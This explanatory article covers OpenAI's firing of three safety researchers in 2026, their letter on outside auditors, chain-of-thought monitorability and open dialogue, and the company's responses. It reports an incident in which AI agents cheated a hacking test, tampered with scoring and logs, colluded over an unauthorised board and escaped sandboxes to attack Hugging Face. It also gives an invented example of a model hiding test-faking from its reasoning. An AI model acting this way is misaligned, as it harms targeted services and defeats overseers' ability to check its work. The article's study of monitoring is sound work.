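# OpenAI's response to the October 2026 letter from three fired safety researchers

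## The firings, the letter and what it asked for

In October 2026, an OpenAI research manager wrote to staff that he fully agreed with the recommendations of three safety researchers the company had just fired. OpenAI also said it would go ahead with a plan to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it did not reverse the firings.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni used a four-page open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to urge the company to keep its promise about outside auditors, keep its models' reasoning readable, and protect open discussion of risk between its staff and the wider safety field. They did not ask for their jobs back, so OpenAI could in principle follow all their recommendations without reversing the dismissals. But the dismissals may make open discussion harder to achieve, because employees who have watched colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over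 sensitive information may hesitate to talk to anyone outside the company.

### From the break-in to the letter

The dispute stems from a security incident. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing ground and used stolen credentials to get into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. (An agent here is a language model that runs code and uses other tools by itself over many steps.) The agents were looking for information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

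OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, to examine how the agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's premises over a total of six days. Their report came out in late August, together with OpenAI's own.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents worked out a universal cheat for ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, within four hours. They then spent days working together to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and some of these efforts involved trying to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents took part. Each ran in its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, but they communicated through an unauthorised message board. According to METR figures in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents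 attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), the board held more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly. Earlier accounts had put the number of attackers at one or two. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributed the incident mainly to a prototype research model that the company had never intended to release.

METR's inquiry was narrow. OpenAI decided which dates counted as the incident, 7 to 13 July, and METR's three investigators could hardly read everything the agents had written to each other in the six days they had. OpenAI could also redact the report. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces the investigators' opening statement that, except in places they had marked, the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Even so, outsiders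 had investigated a serious safety failure from inside an AI company and published their findings. The three fired researchers, two of whom had worked on the investigation from OpenAI's side, wrote that it was among their proudest achievements.

The events of the autumn followed quickly:

- On 1 September the news site The Information published an article about a technique behind GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, and the concerns it had raised. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, connects that article with worries about whether people could still monitor the model.
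- In early September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.
- On 12 September Sam Altman, the chief executive, promised independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access.
- On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported the firings. OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information, and they say they acted within their jobs and the company's norms.
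- On 7 October the same newspaper reported the existence and contents of their letter.
- On 8 October the researchers published the letter themselves. That day Blick's *Licenciés par OpenAI, ils dénoncent les risques de l'IA* (2026) carried a report by the news agency AFP, which had obtained part of the manager's internal note.
- On 9 October OpenAI defended the dismissals in a post on X. Its investigation, the company wrote in the post that appears in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information".
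- On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced its first four outside assessors, METR among them.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Much of the letter depends on the idea of a chain of thought, the text that a current language model usually writes before it answers a hard question or takes an action. This text includes intermediate results, plans, guesses and corrections. The model produces text one small piece at a time and can do only a limited amount of computation for each piece, so on a long problem it has to write down intermediate steps and refer back to them, much as a person does long division on paper. As long as this remains true, people can read part of the reasoning behind a model's decision.

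Safety teams read this text themselves, or have a second model read it, and look for signs that the model that wrote it intends to cheat, hide something or go beyond its instructions. The text may show a plan before the model acts on it. It may also show the purpose of an action that looks harmless by itself, which a log of commands and file changes often doesn't show.

An invented example shows how reading a model's chain of thought can help and how it can fail. Suppose a model has to fix a program that sorts lists, and five automated tests check the result. Its chain of thought might read, "Two of the five tests still fail. The tests only ever use these five lists, so I can store the correct answers and return them." Anyone who reads this knows that the model is about to fake the repair. But it might instead read, "Two of the five tests still fail. I will change how the program handles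 these inputs. All five pass now." The model has stored the same five answers, and every sentence it wrote is true. Someone who saw only the reasoning would approve the work, and would have to read the code to find the trick.

Monitorability is how well a person or a second model can detect a model's relevant behaviour or intentions by reading its chain of thought. It is a matter of degree and can vary by behaviour, so a model whose chain of thought reveals its shortcuts in programming may reveal nothing about other kinds of behaviour. An open admission in the text is strong evidence of cheating, but text with no sign of cheating is rather weak evidence of honesty.

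Chains of thought can become less informative for several reasons, even if no developer wants them to. Developers commonly train models by rewarding good final results. This doesn't encourage legible intermediate text, which can drift into shorthand that is useful to the model but hard for people to understand. If developers also penalise text that mentions cheating, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it. More capable models can do more of a problem in their internal calculations, so they have less need to write out their reasoning. A company may also adopt what the researchers call an unmonitorable architecture, a design in which much of the reasoning never appears as readable text. This last change is the easiest to write a rule about because, unlike the others, it requires a deliberate decision.

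A model might also learn to tailor its chain of thought to whoever reads it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, already allowed for this possibility. It sorts models into three tiers by how hard they would be to keep under control. The middle tier covers models that can reliably evade detection, including "the capability to evade chain of thought monitoring". In the top tier, monitoring of the model and its chain of thought can no longer reliably detect or rule out that the model is escaping human control. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory, but they show that the company regarded the failure of chain of thought monitoring as a mark of a more dangerous model some months before the three researchers wrote to it.

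Before they joined OpenAI, the three researchers started a position paper on the subject. "Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" appeared in July 2025, with co-authors from several competing AI companies and from research institutes. Korbak and Balesni were the lead authors, and Pachocki also put his name to it. The group argued that reading chains of thought is worthwhile even though it will miss some misbehaviour, and that the opportunity to do so could easily disappear. They recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. By October 2026 the three researchers had taken the harder position that companies should not go ahead with certain decisions at all.

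### The researchers and the bodies they wrote to

Korbak was the closest of the three to both technical matters in the letter. He wrote his doctorate on using reinforcement learning (training by reward) to align language models, and later applied such techniques at Anthropic, a rival AI company. Korbak and colleagues write that he came to OpenAI to work on chain-of-thought monitorability, co-wrote the company's safety strategy and helped look for the root cause of the drop in monitorability in Astra-class models. He was also METR's technical point of contact during the Hugging Face investigation.

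In 2023 Balesni became a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for misaligned behaviour. There he was one of the first people to notice that models were starting to recognise when they were being evaluated. At OpenAI he worked on alignment evaluations and monitorability, took part in the Hugging Face investigation, and led an effort to get several companies to commit to preserving monitorability. Apollo Research is one of the four outside assessors OpenAI announced in November.

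Wang's background is more in policy and procedure. She was an intern on OpenAI's policy research team in 2019, led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and returned to OpenAI in 2025, where she co-led the programme on safety cases. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, three days before the news of the firings, defines safety cases as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk" of the sort that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI wrote that such documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and that it was still building towards full safety cases. Wang also coined the term "pacing". The petition *Pacing the Frontier*, which 394 OpenAI employees signed, popularised it.

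These accounts of their careers come from the researchers themselves, but the outline is not in dispute. Forlini also identifies Korbak as METR's contact, says Balesni worked on the Hugging Face inquiry, and describes Wang as a program manager on the safety team.

The researchers addressed the letter to three bodies that they said "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". The most powerful is the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee oversees safety and security practices across OpenAI and can halt the release of a model. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs it. Fortune (2025) reported that regulators in California and Delaware made his oversight a key part of the 2025 agreements that let OpenAI change its business structure.

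The Safety Advisory Group is lower in the organization and works more closely with the models. It assesses whether a proposed deployment is safe and makes recommendations, which leadership can overrule. OpenAI uses these recommendations when it documents why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of AI companies' safety practices by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, recommends removing leadership's power to overrule the group.

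The Mission Advisory Council's role is less clear. The researchers count it among the overseers of safety, as an advisory body, but OpenAI's May governance framework assigns duties to the committee and the advisory group and does not mention the council.

### The three recommendations

On outside auditors, the researchers asked only for what OpenAI had already promised. They wrote that the company must stick to its public commitments of September to "embed third-party safety auditors within the organization", and that the firings "should not be used as a pretext for stepping away from those partnerships". An embedded assessor, as the company later called such an auditor, is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company with access to its internal models, data or staff. The researchers worried that OpenAI might end its work with METR outright, or keep outside auditors but give them "much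 more limited access and scope". The arrival of auditors at OpenAI's offices would therefore not be enough to satisfy the recommendation. Any later arrangement has to be compared with the standard the researchers took from Altman's own words, which was ongoing and employee-like access.

The recommendation on monitorability is the most demanding. Korbak and colleagues say that nobody in the industry yet knows how to safely develop and deploy a model that people cannot monitor, and that monitorability is already getting worse. They conclude that as long as companies rely on monitorability for safety, OpenAI and its competitors "should not move forward with developments that further decrease monitorability".

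The word "developments" covers new architectures and, on a natural reading, also training methods that make the text less revealing without changing the architecture. "Further" sets the baseline at the present state, so the researchers did not ask OpenAI to withdraw Astra or to regain what it had already lost. The rule would lapse if some other method could one day do what reading chains of thought does now.

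The three researchers did not say how to measure monitorability, how large a drop would count as a decrease, or who should decide whether a particular change qualifies. These omissions are understandable in a four-page letter written within about a week of losing their jobs. But as a result, a manager can sincerely agree with the principle while his company builds a model that the three would have objected to, and nobody could settle the argument from the letter alone.

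Part of this recommendation concerns other companies. If a less readable design turns out to be cheaper or more capable, a company that gives it up alone will fall behind those that do not. The researchers quoted Pachocki, who had said he wanted "to prevent a race into unmonitorable architectures" and that monitorability was "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". They added that they hoped OpenAI would support its employees in making industry-wide coordination possible, which was the work Balesni had been doing when the company fired him.

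Their remaining recommendation was that OpenAI continue to support open dialogue between its safety researchers and the rest of the field. They asked the company to reaffirm publicly that staff may raise concerns "both internally and externally", to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and to let the letter circulate widely among staff. This is easier to check than the request about monitorability, because a public statement and written rules either exist or do not. It is harder to check whether they have the effect the researchers wanted. A ban on all informal contact with outsiders would satisfy their request for rules "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are", but it would also eliminate the "high-bandwidth channels" through which they wanted staff to work with external organisations.

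## The internal note seen by AFP

AFP quoted twenty words of the manager's note to staff, all in French. Blick, a Swiss newspaper, had the dispatch on its website by 8:29 a.m. UTC on 8 October, and Noovo Info published it in Quebec about eighty minutes later as *Licenciés par OpenAI, trois chercheurs l’appellent à ne pas créer d’IA* (2026). Both outlets printed the same wire text, so their agreement confirms what AFP wrote but is not independent evidence of what the note said. It was about 1:30 a.m. in San Francisco at 8:29 UTC, so the manager had probably written the note by 7 October, the day the Wall Street Journal revealed the letter.

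The quotations are short enough to set beside the words AFP put around them:

| Words AFP quoted | In English | What they referred to, in AFP's paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| "tout à fait d'accord" | fully in agreement | the three researchers' recommendations |
| "de la plus haute importance" | of the utmost importance | being able to check step by step how models reach a decision |
| "Nous ne licencions pas des employés parce qu'ils expriment des inquiétudes" | We do not fire employees because they express concerns | (a complete sentence) |

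The manager's own words show that he fully agreed with something and considered something extremely important, but readers depend on AFP's paraphrase for what those things were. There is no particular reason to doubt it, but a paraphrase for general readers can easily blur distinctions that the letter depends on.

AFP also reported that the extract it saw did not mention the misconduct OpenAI alleged, which the dispatch describes as passing sensitive information to an outside evaluation group and others without following procedure. The manager may have discussed the allegations in a part of the note that AFP did not see, so the omission is no evidence that he privately thought the dismissals unjustified or was avoiding the subject.

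His sentence about firing people is general and in the present tense. It rules out one reason for dismissing the three but gives no other. A manager could sincerely deny firing anyone for raising a concern and still defend firing an employee over how they discussed it with an outside organisation, which is a case the researchers care about. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI used almost the same sentence in its public statement of 9 October, writing that it had never dismissed employees for raising concerns and does not do so now. The resemblance suggests that the manager was giving the company's position as well as his own.

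### How the words reached the public

AFP says the note was "transmise en partie à l'AFP" (passed on in part to AFP) but does not say who passed it on. OpenAI's press office may have supplied the extract, or an employee may have leaked it. A press officer would have had an obvious motive for choosing these lines, which present a company that shares its critics' aims and does not punish dissent. But an employee who wanted to hold managers to their word might have chosen the same ones. Somebody decided which part of the note AFP would see, and the missing part could contain conditions or exceptions.

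The manager presumably wrote in English, so an English version of AFP's quotations is a translation of a translation, which adds some uncertainty. "Tout à fait d'accord" could stand for "fully agree" or "completely agree", but the difference matters little. The paraphrase about checking decisions step by step matters more. It probably stands for "monitorability" or "chain-of-thought monitorability", terms that few newspaper readers would know. If so, AFP's explanation overstates what monitoring can show, since even a highly monitorable model may leave steps out of its chain of thought. The manager may have endorsed this more modest kind of oversight, while AFP's readers would have thought he had endorsed a full audit of each decision.

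### Whether Mark Chen was the author

AFP called the author "un responsable de la recherche d'OpenAI" and gave no name. The French word "responsable" can describe the manager of a small team or a senior executive.

The obvious candidate to have written the note is Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. The summary above Forlini's article of 9 October describes the company's response as "an internal memo and public-facing statement", and the photograph at the top shows Chen at a news conference in Tokyo in June. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* also reports a separate memo in which Chen told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was VP of Research and Safety.

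But that reorganisation also shows why a job description cannot identify the author. Glaese is a senior research manager too, and so is Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. AFP's use of "il" ("he") counts a little against Glaese, although French writers also use the masculine for a person whose sex they do not want to reveal. Pachocki is unlikely because AFP named him and gave his title later in the same dispatch, when it reported his remarks on GPT-6 Astra, and it would have been odd to describe him only vaguely a few paragraphs earlier. Chen remains the best guess among these three. His authorship is plausible but unconfirmed, since OpenAI has other research managers and an editor's choice of photograph does not attribute the memo to him.

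How much the note matters depends partly on the writer's role at the company. A chief research officer probably has a large say in which models the company trains, so his full agreement with a limit on model design would be a considerable concession. The manager of a single team could agree just as fully without being able to stop the company from exceeding that limit.

### What "fully agree" covers

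AFP used the plural, "leurs recommandations", which most naturally means that the manager endorsed everything the researchers had asked for. But the dispatch describes only one of their requests. AFP said that the letter focused on the text AI models produce before they act, and that this text might become opaque to human overseers. It did not report that the researchers had also asked for embedded auditors and open dialogue with outside safety organisations.

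AFP may not have had the full letter. It credited the Wall Street Journal with revealing the letter and describing its contents, and it said the letter was addressed to OpenAI's board, when only one of the three bodies Korbak and colleagues wrote to is a board committee. The researchers had not yet released the letter either; according to BNN Bloomberg, they did so only hours before the company's statement of 9 October. The manager could have read the whole letter before he replied, because the three had emailed it inside OpenAI and asked for it to circulate widely. He may have gone through the recommendations one by one. Or he may have written that he fully agreed about monitorability, and AFP may have turned this into agreement with the recommendations in general. The quoted words can be tied only to the recommendation on monitorability.

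The quoted words also do not fulfil the researchers' other requests. The researchers wanted OpenAI to reaffirm publicly that employees may raise concerns both inside and outside the company. The note was a message to staff, not a public statement, and the sentence about not firing people does not mention outside organisations. AFP quoted nothing about auditors.

AFP's report differs from the letter even on monitorability. AFP reported that the researchers called on OpenAI not to develop AI whose reasoning would be illegible to the people monitoring it, but in the letter they ask companies not to go ahead with anything that reduces monitorability further. The letter's demand is stricter, because a model could become much harder to read without becoming illegible. A manager could therefore agree with the demand as AFP described it while preparing a release that the letter would rule out. Noovo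 Info put the call not to create AI with illegible reasoning in its headline, directly above a line saying that a manager "fully agreed". Someone who read only these two lines could reasonably conclude that OpenAI had promised not to build such models, but the manager's quoted words contain no such promise.

Calling monitorability extremely important states a priority, and people often trade one priority against another. Agreeing with all three recommendations means holding the opinion that the company should do several specific things. A commitment not to use a particular design is stronger than either, because the company gives up an option in advance and others can tell if it breaks its word.

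A hypothetical product decision shows how much discretion this leaves. Suppose OpenAI has two candidates for its next coding assistant. The wordy model writes out nearly all of its reasoning. The terse model carries most of its intermediate results from step to step as lists of numbers, writes only a short summary, and costs half as much to run. Engineers run 100 trials of each in which the model tries to slip a security flaw into a program. A monitor that reads what the model writes catches 90 of the wordy model's attempts and 60 of the terse model's.

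The manager in charge believes monitorability is extremely important, so he reports the drop to the company's leaders and delays the launch by two months. His engineers build a second monitor that watches the commands the model runs and the files it changes. Together, the two monitors catch 85 of the terse model's 100 attempts, and the company then launches the model.

Nobody involved was a hypocrite, and the company lost two months and spent money on a problem it could have ignored. But it also went ahead with a design that reduced the number of attempts a reader of the reasoning could catch from 90 to 60, which is what the three researchers had asked companies not to do. If it had committed to not doing this, it would have had to reject the terse model as soon as the trial results came in and pay twice as much to run the wordy one.

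The researchers' rule applies only as long as developers rely on monitorability for safety, and the manager could argue that the additional monitor now provides much of that safety. His critics would reply that 85 is still lower than 90. They might add that the company should have kept the readable model and built the additional monitor anyway. A written policy could settle such a dispute in advance by answering the questions of measurement and authority that the letter left open, but the passages AFP quoted from the note do not address those questions. They also name no model, design or deadline, so they cannot show whether the manager would have launched the terse model.

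### What the note establishes

The evidence that such a note exists is fairly strong. AFP saw part of it, and Forlini separately refers to an internal memo as half of OpenAI's response, though she may have meant a different message. The Associated Press report that ABC News carried on 9 October covers the letter and the company's public statement but doesn't mention a memo, so the note was a small part of the story even in the week it came out.

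By the morning of 8 October, a research manager at OpenAI had told colleagues in writing that he fully agreed, at least about monitorability, with the researchers the company had fired about a week before. He did so while OpenAI was accusing them of mishandling sensitive information, when he could easily have dismissed their letter as a grievance from former employees. His note makes it hard to describe the dispute as one between researchers who value readable reasoning and managers who do not. So does the company's statement the next day, which accepted that keeping models monitorable requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI.

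The note may also be of some use inside the company. An employee who objects to a less readable design can quote a manager's words in support. Anyone at OpenAI who wanted to proceed would then have to argue that the design does not reduce monitorability or that the loss is worth accepting. They could no longer easily claim that only outsiders and former staff took the researchers' concern seriously.

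## OpenAI's stated reasons for the firings and the researchers' accounts

Throughout early October, OpenAI said it had fired the three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. It did not say publicly what the information was, who received it or which policy they had broken. The researchers said the company had privately given each of them a different, more specific reason. Korbak and Balesni said they had been doing their jobs, and Wang said she had opened an email by accident and reported it within minutes.

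### What OpenAI said between 1 and 9 October

In OpenAI's first statement, on 1 October, a spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and so broke the trust that OpenAI's work depends on, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The company also said it had found a pattern of misconduct. The Wall Street Journal reported that some of the material had allegedly gone to an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI did not identify the organisation, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026).

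OpenAI next explained the firings in an internal memo by an unnamed research leader. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the broadcaster the memo and said it had gone to staff on Wednesday, 7 October. TechCrunch also received the memo, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) summarises its coverage. The research leader praised the three researchers' contributions to safety and wrote that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out".

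This is very probably the memo that AFP quoted in French, because it contains the sentence "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns", which matches the one complete sentence in AFP's extract. OpenAI was giving the memo to other reporters, so AFP's extract probably came from the company too. The memo is therefore weaker evidence of what managers thought in private, since OpenAI was willing to let the press read it. NPR quotes some of the English wording, in which the research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. If AFP was translating this phrase, "fully agreed" slightly overstates it.

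After the researchers published their letter on 8 October, OpenAI argued that they had left something out. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. *OpenAI Says Three Fired Safety Researchers Got The Boot* (Welborn, 2026) quotes the company's post on X the next day, which refers to "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". OpenAI also told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once. It similarly told Forlini of a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

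OpenAI was already alleging a pattern, rather than a single offence, on 1 October, before the letter embarrassed it, though the coverage of 9 October could give the impression that it escalated the charge afterwards. The new element in that coverage was the company's claim that the letter was incomplete. This claim helps OpenAI a great deal, because the company can defend the dismissals without answering anything the researchers wrote. Outsiders cannot check the claim without details, and OpenAI has given none.

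OpenAI's description of the rules also changed, from "established company procedures" on 1 October to "clear policies" by 9 October, in the post that CBS News quotes. The new wording looks like a reply to Korbak and colleagues, who had written that "internal policies were being developed in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation. A company can have an established procedure for sending documents to outsiders but no clear rule for a situation it has never faced, such as outside investigators coming in to read what its agents wrote to each other while they attacked another company.

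OpenAI also always referred to the three as a group. A pattern of misconduct among three people could mean that each broke the rules repeatedly or that each did so once. OpenAI's statement to NPR that they had violated policies more than once was ambiguous in the same way. The distinction matters most for Wang, whose account involves a single email.

TechCrunch asked OpenAI which policies the three had allegedly violated, how it had dismissed them and how it protects employees who raise safety concerns. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI did not answer these questions directly. Employers have some good reasons to withhold details of an investigation, such as protecting former employees' privacy, not giving them material for a lawsuit and not repeating a disclosure by explaining exactly what it contained, but these reasons hardly apply to naming the policies.

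### Korbak and METR

Korbak wrote on X that he learned in a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety that the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out of the building, according to the post that Forlini quotes. The only reason he heard was "the way I communicated with METR". He wrote that nobody told him what he had said or done wrong, or when, and that he received nothing in writing.

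"Talking to METR was my job," Korbak added. Nobody seems to dispute this, since he was METR's technical point of contact for the Hugging Face investigation. But by his own account, OpenAI objected to how he had talked to METR, and a person whose job is to talk to an auditor can still disclose too much or use an unapproved channel. OpenAI had limited the investigation to one week in July and reserved the right to redact the report. Korbak presumably knew much that fell outside those limits. If the investigators asked him about any of it, he would have had to decide what he could tell them under policies that were still changing.

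Korbak and colleagues write that he "made every effort to act within OpenAI's policies as they then stood" and did his best to handle a sensitive investigation with care. They also say that close communication with the investigators was essential to building trust. These statements describe his intentions and do not rule out an honest mistake about a rule. Their more general denial is similarly limited, since they say only that they do not "believe" they dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs.

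OpenAI's statements partly support Korbak's account of why it fired him. The company told TechCrunch and NPR that the mishandling went beyond an outside evaluation group, which implies that dealings with such a group were part of its case against him. METR would know what Korbak told it, but it declined to comment to NPR. We can infer little from that, because an organisation that hopes to keep working inside OpenAI has an obvious reason to stay out of a dispute over the company's staff. In November, OpenAI chose METR as one of its first outside assessors, which suggests that it didn't hold Korbak's alleged conduct against METR.

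AFP described the complaint against Korbak differently. Noovo Info's *OpenAI assure que les trois chercheurs n'ont pas été licenciés pour avoir sonné l'alarme* (2026) reports that management attributed Korbak's dismissal to "communications trop fournies", meaning that he had communicated too much. Korbak's post mentions only the manner of his communication. Balesni wrote that the company accused him of talking too much, so the French report may have merged the two accounts.

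### Wang and the executive's email

Wang wrote that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but it did not, and she could not remove it or log out herself. She wrote that the executive's messages appeared together with her own, with nothing to show whose inbox they belonged to, and that she clicked on a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to end her access.

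Wang's account is the easiest of the three to check. If it is accurate, OpenAI has records of a request to IT from before the incident, the time she opened the message, a report to the executive a few minutes later and a second request to IT. She published these details knowing that the company could use the records to contradict her. Inventing them would have been a large risk, so they are probably true.

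The researchers' accounts may still be incomplete. Wang doesn't specify how long she had access after she first asked for it to be removed, or whether she told anyone what the email contained. OpenAI could accept every detail in the letter and still allege that she opened other messages or passed something on, but it has not publicly alleged either.

If that was all that happened, firing Wang was harsh and probably unwise. Companies rely on employees to report their own security mistakes, and employees who expect to be fired for a wrong click have a good reason to keep quiet about it. It would also be hard to call the incident a significant breach of trust, so either OpenAI knows something that Wang left out, or its description of the group greatly exaggerates what she did.

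Her case also fits poorly with the other things OpenAI and the press said about the firings. Early reports were about information that had reached an outside organisation, but nothing in her account involves one. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the three had mishandled "research information", which is an odd way to describe an executive's email unless the email was about research.

### Balesni and the work with other companies

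Balesni wrote on X that he was told in his exit call that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, and said he had never shared any.

At the time, he was trying to get several AI companies to commit to preserving monitorability. Korbak and colleagues write that he discussed this work with board members and top executives, checked in with his managers throughout and "took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them". So he did share materials with outsiders, and the disagreement is about whether he removed enough sensitive detail and whether he had permission.

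Balesni's denial about intellectual property does not fully answer OpenAI's accusation, because "sensitive information" is a broader term. Intellectual property would include code and training methods. A release date, a disagreement among executives, or the fact that an unreleased model had become harder to monitor could be sensitive without being anyone's intellectual property. Balesni's project made it difficult to avoid discussing such things. A rival company that is considering giving up a cheaper or more capable design will want to know whether OpenAI is already using it. He could hardly negotiate without discussing this, but almost any informative answer would reveal something about OpenAI's plans.

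The letter claims an "understanding" that senior people at OpenAI supported the work. Approval of a project does not necessarily cover every document someone shares while working on it. But if board members and executives knew he was holding these talks and his managers heard about them regularly, OpenAI could have told him to share less long before it fired him. The letter does not name any of these people or mention written approval. Their recollections could show whether OpenAI punished him for work that its leaders had encouraged.

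Balesni denied the accusation and called the firings pretextual. In a post quoted by ABC News, he wrote that OpenAI had dismissed the researchers for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. He invited the company to send them any specific concerns and predicted that it would not. He knows first-hand what he shared and what he heard in the exit call, but he inferred the company's motive from how poor its stated reasons seemed to him.

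### The leak to The Information and the board-level memo

All three researchers deny that they were the source of The Information's 1 September article about less monitorable designs. They write that they do not know who was, and that they had no reason to leak the story because it undermined their own attempts to negotiate limits between companies. This is plausible, since a rival that thinks OpenAI has already adopted such a design has less reason to hold back from using one. But people sometimes leak out of alarm even when it damages their own projects, so this argument supports the denial but does not prove it.

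OpenAI did not accuse them of this leak in the statements that the press quoted. The researchers were responding to rumours, and they also denied telling the media about their own dismissals. Nobody has published evidence connecting the leak at the start of September with the firings for mishandling information a month later.

A second rumour is harder to assess. Korbak and colleagues mention "allegations about a shared board-level memo", which they say OpenAI never raised with them and which they believe rest on a mistaken assumption. They do not describe the memo or say who allegedly shared it with whom. Their response is weaker than their flat denial about The Information because they don't say that nobody shared such a memo, though an accusation heard only second-hand is difficult to answer.

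The memo might be part of the breach that OpenAI said went beyond the letter, but the company has not confirmed this. If it is, and if the researchers' account is right, OpenAI fired them without asking for their side of one of its more serious allegations. This may have been legal, because employers in California can usually dismiss people without giving a reason. But it would make OpenAI's investigation less reliable, because often only the accused can supply an innocent explanation.

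### Why both sides could be right about retaliation

OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising concerns, and two of the researchers say it fired them over their contact with outside safety organisations. Both claims could be true. For example, two employees of an AI company might both think its monitoring is too weak. One posts this opinion on X without internal details. The other writes nothing in public but sends an auditor a chart showing how often the monitor misses misbehaviour by an unreleased model, without asking for clearance. The company fires the employee who sent the chart.

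The company can truthfully deny that it punished anyone for raising concerns, because it would also have fired the employee for sending a chart that showed the monitor working perfectly. But the auditor has lost a source of the evidence needed to judge whether the public warning was justified, and other employees have learned to be more careful with auditors. A company that tolerates any amount of public criticism can still make outside scrutiny much harder by strictly controlling information, because an auditor can do little with opinions alone.

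To show that the rule was only an excuse, the researchers would need evidence that OpenAI applied it selectively. The best evidence would be cases of other employees who shared similar material with METR in a similar way and kept their jobs. The three write that their conduct was normal at the time, but they give no examples of colleagues who did the same.

The timing offers some support for their suspicion. Tech Times UK collected their posts from the weeks before the firings. On 10 September Balesni put the chance that AI could kill all humans at more than ten per cent. The next day Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does". Wang responded to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, by warning about rushing towards AI that can improve itself. OpenAI had fired all three by 1 October.

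However, Korbak added in the same post that he was very happy to be allowed to express his unhappiness. Hundreds of OpenAI employees had also signed the petition on pacing AI development, so the company could have fired many other critics if it wanted to punish such opinions. The three also handled unusually sensitive matters, so their work with outsiders or their access to information explains their selection at least as well as their posts do. Still, the public evidence cannot rule out that OpenAI was already annoyed by the posts and therefore looked harder for violations or was less forgiving when it found them.

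Wang wrote that they were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out under suspicious circumstances. Silicon UK reported that in 2024 the company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling future superintelligent AI, for allegedly leaking information. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises Aschenbrenner's account. He said he had given outside researchers a document with the confidential parts removed, and that OpenAI told him he would have received only a warning if he had not also sent the board a memo about poor security.

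### The documents that could settle the dispute

OpenAI and the researchers agree on little beyond the dismissals and the researchers' roles. OpenAI has not publicly confirmed any of the reasons the three say it gave them privately. Only the company has said that there were repeated violations and that the policies were clear. The researchers are the only source for what happened in the exit conversations, the executives' support for Balesni and the sequence of events around Wang's email.

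Written records probably exist for most of this:

| Disputed point | Records that would help | Who probably has them |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Korbak told METR too much | His messages to METR, and the rules for the investigation as they stood on the dates he sent them | OpenAI; METR should have the messages |
| Whether Wang opened one email by accident and reported it | Her requests to IT, the email access log and her message to the executive | OpenAI |
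| Whether Balesni removed enough from his materials and had permission to share them | The versions from before and after he edited them, and his exchanges with managers, executives and board members | OpenAI; the recipients should have the edited versions |
| Whether there was a breach beyond the letter | The findings of the internal investigation and the evidence behind them | OpenAI |

The investigation's findings would be the most useful single document, because they would finally show what OpenAI accuses each person of. But OpenAI wrote the findings, and a finding that someone broke a policy is weaker if the policy was unclear, so the dated policies are needed too. If the relevant rule dates from September, OpenAI can't fairly use it to condemn a message that Korbak sent in August. If the rule was already in force and he had acknowledged it, his argument that the norms were shifting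 would lose most of its strength.

OpenAI controls nearly all of these records, and the researchers presumably lost access to their work accounts when they left, so their versions of events unsurprisingly include no documents. OpenAI could have released a policy or a short description of each violation, but it released neither in the first ten days of the dispute.

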